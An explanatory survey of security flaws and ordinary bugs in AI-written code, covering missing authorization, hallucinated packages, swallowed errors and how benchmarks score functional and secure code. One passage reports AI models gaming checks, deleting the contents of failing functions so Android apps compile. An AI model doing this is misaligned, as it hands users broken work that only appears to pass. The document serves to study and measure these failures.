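# Bugs and security misconfigurations in AI-written code, and why models miss platform-specific permission errors

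## What counts as a bug, a vulnerability or a misconfiguration in AI-written code?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also write computer programs. They first completed single lines or functions for programmers, and now build whole applications from descriptions in ordinary language. Lovable, which sells such a service, reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Much AI-written software does what its users asked for but is unsafe to put on the internet, often because nothing in it specifies who may read a file, call a component or fetch a record.

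### How a coding agent works

A coding model is a language model that writes, changes or reviews code. On its own, it only produces text. A coding agent combines the model with a harness, software that gives the model instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and returns the output of each command to it as text. This cycle repeats until the model stops or the harness reaches a limit.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows one such run from start to finish. An agent running the model Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a missing file that a Java project used to import and export data as archives. It read eleven other files for context, wrote 207 lines and compiled the project. Then it wrote a test program, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and increased its checks from 27 to 33. The code passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests but failed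 all four of their hidden security tests, because the agent had used a parser for YAML, a common data format, in its default mode, which gives an uploaded file too much control over what the program creates. The specification required parsing but no particular method. Agents running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode and passed every test.

Kimi-K3 was not careless in the usual sense. It tested a good deal, but its tests did not catch the danger in the parser.

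A professional programmer reviewing that file might have caught the problem. Deng and colleagues distinguish vibe coding from AI-assisted programming, in which developers still read the code and answer for the design. A vibe coder describes the software they want, leaves the code to an agent and judges the result mostly by trying it out. To find vibe-coded applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, they looked for projects where AI wrote the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of both commits and lines. The median application had 8,254 lines and about eight days between its first and last commits. They infer that little human review happens at that speed, which is plausible, though a commit history does not show who read the code. Wu and colleagues list decisions that go unexamined, including how the code handles untrusted input, how it protects sensitive data and where it enforces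 access limits.

### Invoice 17

Suppose a freelancer asks an agent for a small invoicing app. Customers log in, see a list of their own invoices and click on one to open it. The owner of invoice 17 opens it and sees the right amount, and every test passes. But any other logged-in customer who requests invoice 17 sees it too, because the program checks that the visitor has logged in but never checks that the invoice belongs to them.

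A bug is an error that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. If the app added sales tax twice, that would be a bug and probably nothing more, because customers would see a wrong total but nobody would gain access to anything. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not intend to allow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions of *vulnerability*, and several describe a flaw that someone could exploit to violate the system's security policy.

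The invoice page is vulnerable only because it violates a policy that customers may see only their own invoices. The freelancer never typed that policy. If the page displayed a public price list instead, the same few lines of code would be correct. Whether to call the invoice flaw a bug as well is largely a matter of taste, since the page does everything the freelancer asked for.

Now suppose the app does compare owner and visitor, but it also saves each invoice as a PDF in a cloud storage folder, and a setting opens that folder to the public. The program logic is right, but the invoices leak because of a misconfiguration, which is a setting that leaves a system open. According to its *misconfiguration* entry, NIST generally counts such settings as vulnerabilities, though one of its validation programmes reserves "vulnerability" for software flaws. The choice of definition affects published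 totals. Deng and colleagues use the broad one, and 135 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities they confirmed in real applications were in configuration. The broad definition is also more practical, because the wrong customer can read the invoice whether the fault is in the code or in a setting.

The unguarded page and the public folder are both permission errors, meaning that a rule about who may read, change or run something is missing or wrong. Sometimes the error arises because the code sets no rule, which leaves access to the platform defaults of the operating system, database or cloud service. A new file on Unix gets mode bits (rights for its owner, its group and everyone else), a Windows file gets an access control list of named users and groups, and a hosted database may depend on row-level security, which determines who can see each row. Some defaults refuse access and others grant it. MITRE's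 *CWE-862* entry, on missing authorization, includes a real case of a gateway whose default authorization setting was "Allow". When a program sets no permissions, a reader who has only the code therefore cannot tell which ones apply.

According to the same entry, the flaw can also arise when a single-user application is moved to a setting with many users. If the freelancer had first built the invoicing app for private use, the page would have been fine until customers got accounts.

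### The CWE catalogue

MITRE, a US research corporation, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard numbered catalogue of software weakness types. A CWE weakness is a general condition. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a vulnerability as a specific instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. A sister list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), numbers these instances, and thousands of CVE records can fall under the same CWE number.

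The invoice 17 flaw is CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", which security people more often call an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. MITRE's *CWE-639* entry illustrates it with an invoice lookup. The sample code blocks SQL injection, an attack in which hostile input changes a database command, but it shows any invoice to anyone who requests it. The entry calls the missing protection "horizontal authorization", which means keeping users of equal rank out of each other's records.

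Missing authorization (CWE-862) ranked fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier, and CWE-639 ranked 24th, up from 30th. MITRE ranks weaknesses by how often they appear in CVE records and how severe those vulnerabilities are. Incorrect default permissions (CWE-276) fell just outside the top 25, on MITRE's 2025 "On the Cusp" list.

People assign these numbers, and neighbouring categories overlap. One of the examples under CWE-862 is a message board that shows any private message to any logged-in user, which is the same flaw as the invoice one under a different number. Small differences between neighbouring categories in a published count therefore deserve little weight.

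### Why functional tests pass

A functional test for the invoicing app logs in as the owner of invoice 17, opens the invoice and checks the amount. The app passes this test whether or not it checks that the visitor is the owner. Catching a missing ownership check requires a test that logs in as another customer, requests invoice 17 and passes only if the app refuses. Functional tests mostly confirm that permitted actions succeed, and the refusal went untested here because nobody had asked for it.

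Adding more functional tests does not help find vulnerabilities, and benchmark designers rely on this. For each of its 119 tasks, *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) includes one secure solution and at least one insecure one. Both kinds pass all the functional tests, but only the secure solution passes the security tests. Deng and colleagues call the requirements that the insecure solutions miss "hidden security rules". The software needs them, but the request does not mention them, and their absence often changes nothing a user can see. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), which reuses the CWEval tasks, describes code that passes its functional tests as "functionally plausible" rather than "correct".

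### Three ways to measure security

**Static scanners** look for known insecure patterns in code or settings without running anything. They are cheap and fast, and many companies run them on every change. The simpler ones match the shape of the code, while more advanced ones trace data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Both kinds can give wrong results because of small differences in how code is written. Peng and colleagues tested a rule in CodeQL, a widely used scanner, for detecting unsafe ways of checking a web address. The rule caught two insecure versions of the code, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

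The flaw in the invoice 17 example is harder to detect because the insecure page contains no suspicious pattern and is only missing an authorization check. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) states that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks. MITRE rates automated static analysis as "Limited" for CWE-862 but "High" for CWE-639. The "High" rating is hard to believe in the invoice case. A scanner can trace the invoice number from the request to the database, but the trace looks identical on a page where every customer is allowed to see every record.

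Lunghi and colleagues also measured how much two popular scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, miss. On one set of Python tasks, the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed a security test. On another set, whose makers chose tasks that trigger scanners, they flagged 80% to 94% of the insecure working programs. But they also flagged most of the secure ones, and an AI judge rated 39% to 52% of the flagged working programs safe.

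A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that code is secure. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested 654 Python samples in which the same two scanners had found nothing. One AI agent looked for likely flaws, and another tried to exploit them in isolation. This produced full or partial evidence of a working exploit in 95 samples, or 14.5%. The samples came from collections built around security flaws, so the figure does not apply to everyday code. It could also be too low for these samples, because the second agent tested only the flaws that the first had found.

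**Exploit tests** run the program, attempt a known attack and record whether it succeeds. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) uses them rather than scanners to judge the server side of web applications. Experts wrote attacks that work through the application's public interface, whatever its programming language, and the benchmark also searches the application's database afterwards for badly stored passwords. A successful attack proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that survives may still be open to other attacks, so the share that survive is an upper limit on the share that are secure. An exploit test that requests invoice 17 as the wrong customer would expose the flaw, but it would miss the same flaw on the page that downloads the PDF unless someone had thought to test that page too.

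The tests can be poor. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues found that many tests in an existing collection checked the program's text instead of its behaviour, so a solution could sometimes pass by containing certain comments. They rewrote the tests and added a control to confirm that the vulnerable program still fails when the lines of the fix are pasted in as comments.

**Expert review** is the only one of the three that lets someone ask what the rule should be. According to MITRE's entry on missing authorization, manual analysis may be better than automation for flaws that depend on business rules, but reviewers may not have time to cover enough of the code. Reviewers also disagree. Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label the same 50 AI-written programs as secure or not. The engineers agreed on 33. One called 30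 programs secure and the other 17, mainly because the second was stricter. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36.

The two reviewers in the study by Deng and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.87, but their task was easier. AI agents had already filtered the candidates, and each reviewer started from a specific alleged flaw and could check it against the live website. Their agreement doesn't rule out flaws that nobody alleged, so two outside researchers audited 20 of the applications without seeing the earlier results. They found nothing new, but with a sample of 20, the miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

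### Scoring function and security together

Code that does nothing passes every security test, as Wu and colleagues point out. An invoicing app that shows no invoices to anyone, for example, is safe from the invoice 17 flaw. Lunghi and colleagues saw this problem in practice when a repair method they tried led two models to change the network address on which their applications listened. The share of applications that the researchers could attack fell from 26% and 33% to zero, which would look like a complete success on a security score alone, but none of the applications from either model worked any longer.

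The remedy is to run both kinds of test on the same program and count only the programs that pass both. For N tasks, let F be 1 when a program passes its functional tests and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for its security tests. Then:

functional-and-secure rate = (F₁S₁ + F₂S₂ + … + F_N S_N) / N

The measure of how often code both works and is secure has several names in published work, including "sec_pass@1" in BaxBench and "combined rate" in the study by Lunghi and colleagues. Separate scores for the two properties cannot replace it. If 80 of 100 programs work and 60 are secure, the number that are both could be anywhere from 40 to 60. The uncertainty grows if the two scores come from different sets of tasks. Peng and colleagues criticise this older practice because a model can do well on algorithm puzzles and on security exercises without being able to write a working, secure file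 handler.

The choice of denominator can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose two agents each get 100 requests. The first produces 90 working programs, of which 30 are secure, and the second produces 20, of which 15 are secure. The first ranks higher on the share of requests that yield working, secure code, at 30% against 15%. But two thirds of its working programs are insecure, compared with a quarter of the second's, so it ranks lower when only working programs are counted.

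## What ordinary bugs and poor-quality code do coding models produce?

Most faults in AI-written code are ordinary quality problems rather than security flaws. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits attributed to AI coding tools from 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static scanners on the code just before and after each commit and counted the problems that appeared on changed lines. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. About 89% of these were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it fail. Another 6% were correctness errors, and the rest were security problems.

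Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about one in seven were false alarms. The study has no comparison with human-written code, so it cannot show that models do worse than people. The same commits removed slightly more code smells than they added.

Scanners miss faults that depend on what the software is supposed to do. Including those, six kinds of ordinary fault recur in published cases: misread requirements, references to things that do not exist, duplicated code, edits that pass the tests without solving the problem, fixes that break something else, and errors that the program catches and ignores.

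### Misread requirements

A coding model can meet most of a request and still miss one of its conditions. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. Each task gives the agent a bug report and one extra condition, adapted from a reviewer's comment on a real change. In one task, a data library silently accepts data types it does not support. The report asks for an explicit error, and the extra condition is that the error message must name the type. A repair that raises an error without naming the type fixes the bug but does not meet the condition.

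Across four models, 221 (34%) of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests broke a condition the agents had been given in writing. The rate for everyday requests is probably lower, because He and colleagues kept only conditions that a working repair could plausibly violate. But an unwritten rule, such as who may open invoice 17, is presumably even easier to miss.

### Functions, variables and packages that do not exist

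In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, the coding agent Devin added a function call that passed a variable named `cache`. Nothing in the function defined `cache`, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. According to Liu and colleagues, the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. Undefined names made up 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness errors in their data.

Models also recommend packages that don't exist. A package is ready-made code that developers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a plausible package name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install it. This attack is called slopsquatting.

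Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were of packages that didn't exist. In a 2024 study that used the same questions, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open-source models 21.7%. The one open-weight model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 4.8%, so the gap between commercial and open models has closed among the leading ones, though smaller models may still do worse.

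Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, which were too high partly because those versions counted some correct code as wrong. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Only 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, but at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

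Churilov did not test agents that can look packages up. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another, but the installation succeeds if someone has already registered the name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Checking that a package exists is not enough. Churilov's rates also exclude such cases, because Churilov counted a name as invented only if it was missing from the registry when the model produced it.

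### Duplicated code

When an agent rewrites a function that the project already has, the copy usually works and the tests pass, but someone has to make every later correction twice. If two pages of the invoicing app each have their own copy of the ownership check, fixing one copy doesn't fix the other.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents 75 series of five tasks in five Python libraries. The later tasks built on functions from the earlier ones. Each task began a new session, with the agent's earlier code still in the project and a list of its functions in the request. The share of series containing a rewritten copy of an existing function rose from 13.8% after the first task to 50.8% after the fifth, while pass rates barely changed.

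The agents opened nearly all of the functions they needed from their own earlier code, but the share they called fell from 83.9% in the second task to 69.1% in the fifth. When Ma and colleagues gave one model, Qwen3.7-plus, the functions' complete source code instead of a list of the functions, reuse fell from 67.8% to 29.2%, about the same as with no information at all. The list had also encouraged the agent to reuse the functions, which may account for part of the difference.

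Studies conflict on whether AI agents duplicate code more than human programmers do. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) studied 617 pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers can merge or reject) in one project, crewAI. They scored each by how closely any new function resembled an existing one. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and humans' averaged 0.15. But *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplicated lines in human-written files, mostly copied from one file to another.

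Both results could be right. Huang and colleagues compared code by meaning because they expected models to write the same logic again in different words, whereas people often copy and paste. Counting duplicated lines catches pasted code but misses much of the rewritten code. However, the evidence that agents rewrite logic this way more than people do comes from a single project.

### Edits that satisfy the tests

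*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an incorrect patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 agent that passed the project's test. The patch was meant to fix a bug in how seaborn, a Python charting library, fitted curves to data with missing values. Either coordinate of a point can be missing, but the test covered only data in which both coordinates had gaps. The patch could therefore have passed without the agent tailoring it to the test.

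Other cases look more like evasion. Ran, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AppForge*, asked models to write Android apps, then showed them the errors that stopped the apps from compiling. In 91% of tasks, GPT-4.1 deleted the contents of the faulty functions instead of repairing them, which removed the features along with the errors. Kimi K2 did the same in 65% of tasks. Both models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

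### Fixes that break something else

GitHub Copilot cleaned up a performance-testing script in Intel's librealsense project by replacing a number with a named constant, but it never defined the constant. The script then crashed, and Liu and colleagues report that a maintainer fixed it more than three weeks later.

A change can also break code outside the project. He et al. describe a proposed change to Pydantic, a Python library that many other programs depend on. The new feature worked, but it altered a public format, and a reviewer pointed out that this would break code written for the old one. The contributor added an optional setting instead. Both versions would have passed tests that covered only the new feature.

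### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives agents 500 real bug reports and judges their repairs with each project's tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects whether they would merge such repairs. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

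METR used the 68% to adjust for how strict the reviewers were. After that adjustment, the reviewers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported problem.

The reviewers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the agents had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their work. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate for current models may be much lower.

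### What happened after maintainers merged the code

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed real changes by five agents after maintainers had accepted them, whereas METR's reviewers made hypothetical decisions about old bugs. The sample contains 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset that records which agent opened each one. They date from December 2024 to July 2025 and come from projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub.

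For comparison, Kraishan took 4,027 human pull requests from the same period, drawn from 810 projects where agents also worked, and capped the number from each project so that none would dominate. For each merged change, Kraishan identified the file it altered most and retrieved later commits to that file over the next 90 days. The change counted as reverted if the message on any of those commits described it as a revert, meaning that it undid earlier work.

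| Author | Pull requests | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |
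| Humans | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% | – |

An odds ratio below 1 means changes were less likely to be reverted than human changes. Codex's changes were clearly less likely to be reverted, and Devin's were clearly more likely. The results for the other three were too close to the human baseline to show a clear difference.

These differences may not come from the agents. The revert figures cover 23,248 agent changes, but only 9,750 of the agent pull requests came from the 810 shared projects, so at least 58% of those changes came from projects with no human sample. A project that seldom reverts anything would make its agents look good. Users also chose which tasks to give to which agent. The method misses bad code that a maintainer rewrites without reverting, and it may count a revert of some other change to the same file.

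Kraishan also measured the number of follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. Claude Code had by far the lowest median, at 0.5 against 5.3 for humans, but this is mostly because its changes were larger. The measure divides commits to one file by the lines in the whole change, and Claude Code's median change was 495 lines long against 52 for humans, so both gaps are roughly tenfold. In the raw commit counts, which are a better guide, files that Copilot had changed needed somewhat less follow-up than those that humans had changed, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code differed negligibly from humans.

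The burden on reviewers varied more. Copilot's pull requests drew an average of 3.6 human reviews. Claude Code's waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. The review data cover only part of each agent's work and none of the human sample.

METR's result and Kraishan's are compatible because Kraishan followed only changes that had passed review, and maintainers had merged fewer than half of Copilot's. Agent code that passes review seems to last about as well as human code, at least for 90 days, but the review is still necessary.

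### Swallowed errors

Most programming languages let a program catch an error and then, for example, try again or warn the user. A handler that catches every error and does nothing hides the failure. Claude Code wrote one for ArchiveBox, a web-archiving tool, so when the program could not read a file of saved data, it ignored the error and carried on. The project fixed this within hours. Overly broad error handling was the most common single problem that Liu and colleagues found, with 41,374 cases.

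*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 AI-written files with 955 human-written files of the same languages and similar sizes. A scanner found 263 error-handling faults in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Parris developed the scanner and did not match the files by purpose, so the difference is only suggestive. However, the scanner found more background-task faults in the human files (96, against 80 in the AI files), so it was not simply biased towards human code. Parris suspects that training on human ratings teaches models to avoid visible crashes, but the study does not test this.

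Swallowed errors are especially harmful in code that checks something. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an audit inside the software that runs an AI agent. The audit counted only checks that reported "fail". Checks that crashed reported "error" instead, so the audit missed them and reported no problems.

The same mistake in a login check lets strangers in. Suppose the invoicing app contains this code:

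```python
def open_invoice(request):
    try:
        check_login(request)   # raises an error if the login is invalid
    except Exception:
        log.warning("login check failed")
    return invoice_page(request)
```

When a visitor has no valid login, `check_login` raises an error. The handler catches the error and only logs it, so the program continues to the last line and shows the invoice. Security engineers say that such a program "fails open". The programmer can make it fail closed by having the handler refuse the request, or by removing the handler so that the error stops the function.

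A test with a valid login passes whether or not the code has this flaw, so exposing it takes a test without one. A subtler version of the flaw would pass both tests. Suppose `check_login` returns a refusal for a bad login, which the program handles correctly, and raises an error only when it can't reach the login database. The app then rejects bad logins as long as the database is available, but lets everyone in during an outage. To catch this, someone has to disconnect the database on purpose and try to open an invoice.

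## How often is AI-written code insecure?

In the Last Secure Code Benchmark (Wu et al., October 2026), the best of six coding agents wrote code that was both functional and secure on 25.1% of the tasks (113 of 450), though its code worked on 91.1%. In other recent tests, agents wrote functional and secure code about 90% of the time, while an audit of live applications found vulnerabilities in 91% of them. These figures can all be right because the tests and the audit measured different things.

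### Tasks built from real vulnerabilities

The benchmark starts from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 115 come from public CVE records, and security experts adapted the other 35 from Java code at their own companies. Wu and colleagues turned each vulnerability into three tasks by deleting the flawed code and different amounts of the code around it. One vulnerability, for example, is in a service that connects storage drives to a server. In the smallest task, the agent rewrites the function that builds and runs the system command; in the middle one, the whole file; and in the largest, the whole package. The median number of lines of code removed is 94 for the smallest tasks, 480 for the middle ones and 2,480 for the largest.

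None of the specifications mentions security. The one for the storage service describes the command to run but not how the program should start it, and some methods let a malicious file path inject a second command. On the file-sized version, four of the six agents chose a safe method.

Each agent gets one attempt at a task, without internet access, and its code is scored with hidden tests. The median task has 11 functional tests and five security tests. Wu and colleagues kept a set of tests only if the vulnerable version of the original program passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both.

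| Model | Working code | Working and secure | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% |

Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6-Sol by two tasks, which is too few to rank them. On 297 of the 450 tasks, Fable 5's code worked but failed the security tests, so a user who accepted any working code would have shipped a vulnerability about two-thirds of the time. Fable 5 avoided 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities at one or more of the three sizes, but only 18 at all three. On 252 tasks, no agent produced code that both worked and was secure.

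Overall, code for larger tasks was no less secure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's combined rate fell from 22.7% on the smallest tasks to 16.0% on the largest, mostly because less of its code worked, although Wu and colleagues write that the rate held steady or rose with size for every model. The fairest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six agents wrote working code at every size. On those, four agents did better on the largest tasks than on the smallest, and two did somewhat worse. GPT-5.6-Sol improved most, from 23.1% to 42.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the flawed design around it, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks.

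In the archive-import task, one setting made the code from three of the six agents insecure. Kimi-K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 all left the YAML parser in its default mode instead of its safe mode. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also failed, because its file did not compile, so only two agents passed. The 14 functional tests missed the flaw because both modes read ordinary archives correctly. The four security tests uploaded hostile archives, and in default mode the server carried out the instructions hidden in each one.

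### Why 25% is not an everyday rate

Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. They ranked public vulnerabilities by project size and by how many files and lines the repair changed, then took the hardest in each language. The experts who made the final selection favoured the most severe types of weakness. The mix of types matters a great deal because the six agents' combined rate ranged from 34% on memory errors to under 1% on exposure of private information.

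The benchmark may also penalise models for having memorised the original projects. When the experts examined 20 failures per model, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code from memory, including the flaw. When a user asks for something new, the model has no such original to copy. Some of Fable 5's other failures occurred because Anthropic's safety filters rejected the attempt.

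Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which also paid for the computing. Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models tested, helped write the tests and drafted the specifications. It finished third, which gives little reason to suspect it had an advantage, and Wu and colleagues see no sign of one. A model might still find specifications in its own style easier to follow, but that wouldn't explain the low rates for the other five models.

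The benchmark cannot show that agents are worse than people, because every task comes from a place where the original developers wrote a vulnerability. Their own success rate on these tasks is therefore zero.

The same problem affects *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which was meant to compare agents fairly with humans. Its 105 tasks come from the histories of 41 C and C++ projects. Each task restores a project to its state just before the commit in which a developer introduced a memory error, then gives an agent the same job. The best combination, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of the tasks. This shows that agents often fail where people failed, but comparing their overall error rates would also require tasks that the developers got right.

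The SecureVibeBench score is strict in two other ways. A solution counts as incorrect if it behaves differently from the developer's version in any of the project's tests, and it loses its "secure" label if a static scanner raises a new warning, even a false one. The tested models date from 2025.

### The same model on other tasks

Newer models do far better on some tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes one, in which Claude Code ran Sonnet 5.5.

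The agent attempted 48 programming tasks five times each. Its instructions included checking that the code compiled and behaved as specified, but did not mention security. The code was both functional and secure in 86.7% of attempts.

Differences between models cannot explain the whole gap between 25% and 87%, because a single model's score can vary almost as much. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 24.7% on the Last Secure Code Benchmark and 31% on its memory-error tasks, but 91.0% on a different set of memory-safety tasks. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built that set from 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects for *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. Their tests were lighter, as code counted as working if the project compiled, and as secure if one input known to trigger the original flaw no longer did so.

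Sun and colleagues tested whether agents copy vulnerabilities from nearby code by preparing two versions of each project. Both versions had the same gap and instructions, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 91.0% on the secure version and 42.0% on the insecure one.

All five models in the experiment, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did 25 to 49 percentage points worse when the surrounding code was insecure. The experiment had only 20 tasks, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application next to unrelated ones. Insecure neighbours lowered the combined rate by an average of 3.4 points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. An agent's security rate therefore depends partly on the project it works in, and a rate measured on well-kept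 code may be too high for a neglected project.

### Live applications

Benchmarks test one piece of code at a time, but Deng and colleagues audited 200 complete vibe-coded web applications that were already online. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%). They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated 65.77% of them Critical or High. Broken access control, the category that includes the invoice 17 flaw, was the largest group, with 339 vulnerabilities across 64% of the applications.

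Deng and colleagues started with 74,800 GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They removed very small and very large projects, tutorials, and projects with almost no documentation, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 projects that AI had written almost entirely, of which 8,695 were web applications. Only 984 of those applications had a working public address, and the 200 are a random sample of them. The results therefore describe open-source web applications built almost entirely with AI and put online. They may not hold for private company software, or for projects in which a programmer rewrote much of the code.

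Two AI agents each searched every application for flaws twice, with different security instructions, and filed 11,150 reports. Deng and colleagues merged duplicates and excluded flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. An automated check reduced these to 1,287, and the two human reviewers accepted 1,186. The same search found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application. That makes a large undercount unlikely, although Juice Shop is well known, so the models may have seen many of its flaws in training.

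The 91% figure counts an application with one minor flaw the same as one with 12 serious flaws. But the vulnerable applications had a median of six vulnerabilities, and only 9.36% of all the vulnerabilities were rated Low.

The study did not audit human-written applications for comparison. Deng and colleagues print their results next to figures from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of web security risks. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data, against 64% in the audit. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because the data differ in scope and search method. An intensive search by four AI auditors would probably find more flaws in human-written applications too. A fair test would run the same audit on similar small applications written by people.

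### Figures from scanners and AI reviewers

Many published rates count warnings that nobody has confirmed with an attack. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, followed more than 100 models for a year and found that 56% of their code passed its security checks.

DryRun Security, which also sells a scanner, had three AI coding agents each build a family health application and a browser game. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, DryRun's scanner found at least one issue in 26 of 30 pull requests, or 87%. Scans of the individual pull requests found 143 issues, while scans of the six finished applications found 53. The health application's starting code had nine issues, and the 53 include any that remained. The two kinds of scan work differently, so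 the lower number does not mean that the agents fixed the other issues.

When an AI reviewer is asked for a list of flaws, the number it reports may reflect the limit it was given rather than the number of flaws in the code. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three scripts an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from websites, one to send emails from a template and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts for vulnerabilities and was told to list no more than five per script. It listed exactly five for each, 45 in total.

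The total may therefore reflect the five-flaw limit more than the code. Merging duplicates left 17 types of flaw, nine of which appeared in scripts from all three chatbots. Kahn and Hastings conclude that the task matters more than the choice of chatbot. They may be right, but the limit also hides any difference between a script with five flaws and one with 15. Some of the 17 types, such as unused code, are hardly vulnerabilities, and the study did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of them. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, only 56% of the distinct flaws that AI reviewers reported held up when checked.

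### Comparisons with human code

The evidence comparing agents with people is more favourable to agents, but it covers only flaws that are easy to recognise. Kraishan searched the added code in agent and human pull requests for "security smells", patterns that suggest a risk without proving one. Agent code was less likely to contain a smell (odds ratio 0.63), mainly because agents less often wrote passwords or keys directly into the code or used commands that run text as a program.

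About two thirds of the agent pull requests in Kraishan's sample came from OpenAI Codex, so the combined result mostly reflects that one agent.

*Trust but Verify?*, by Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, used the same public dataset but looked only at sensitive files, such as build scripts, cloud settings and files that might hold passwords. Two language models flagged at least one smell in 38.9% of 4,022 agent pull requests. Of the warnings, 82.3% concerned software supply chain problems, such as installing whichever version of a package is newest instead of naming one. This is risky because a later version could contain malware, but it does not by itself give an attacker access.

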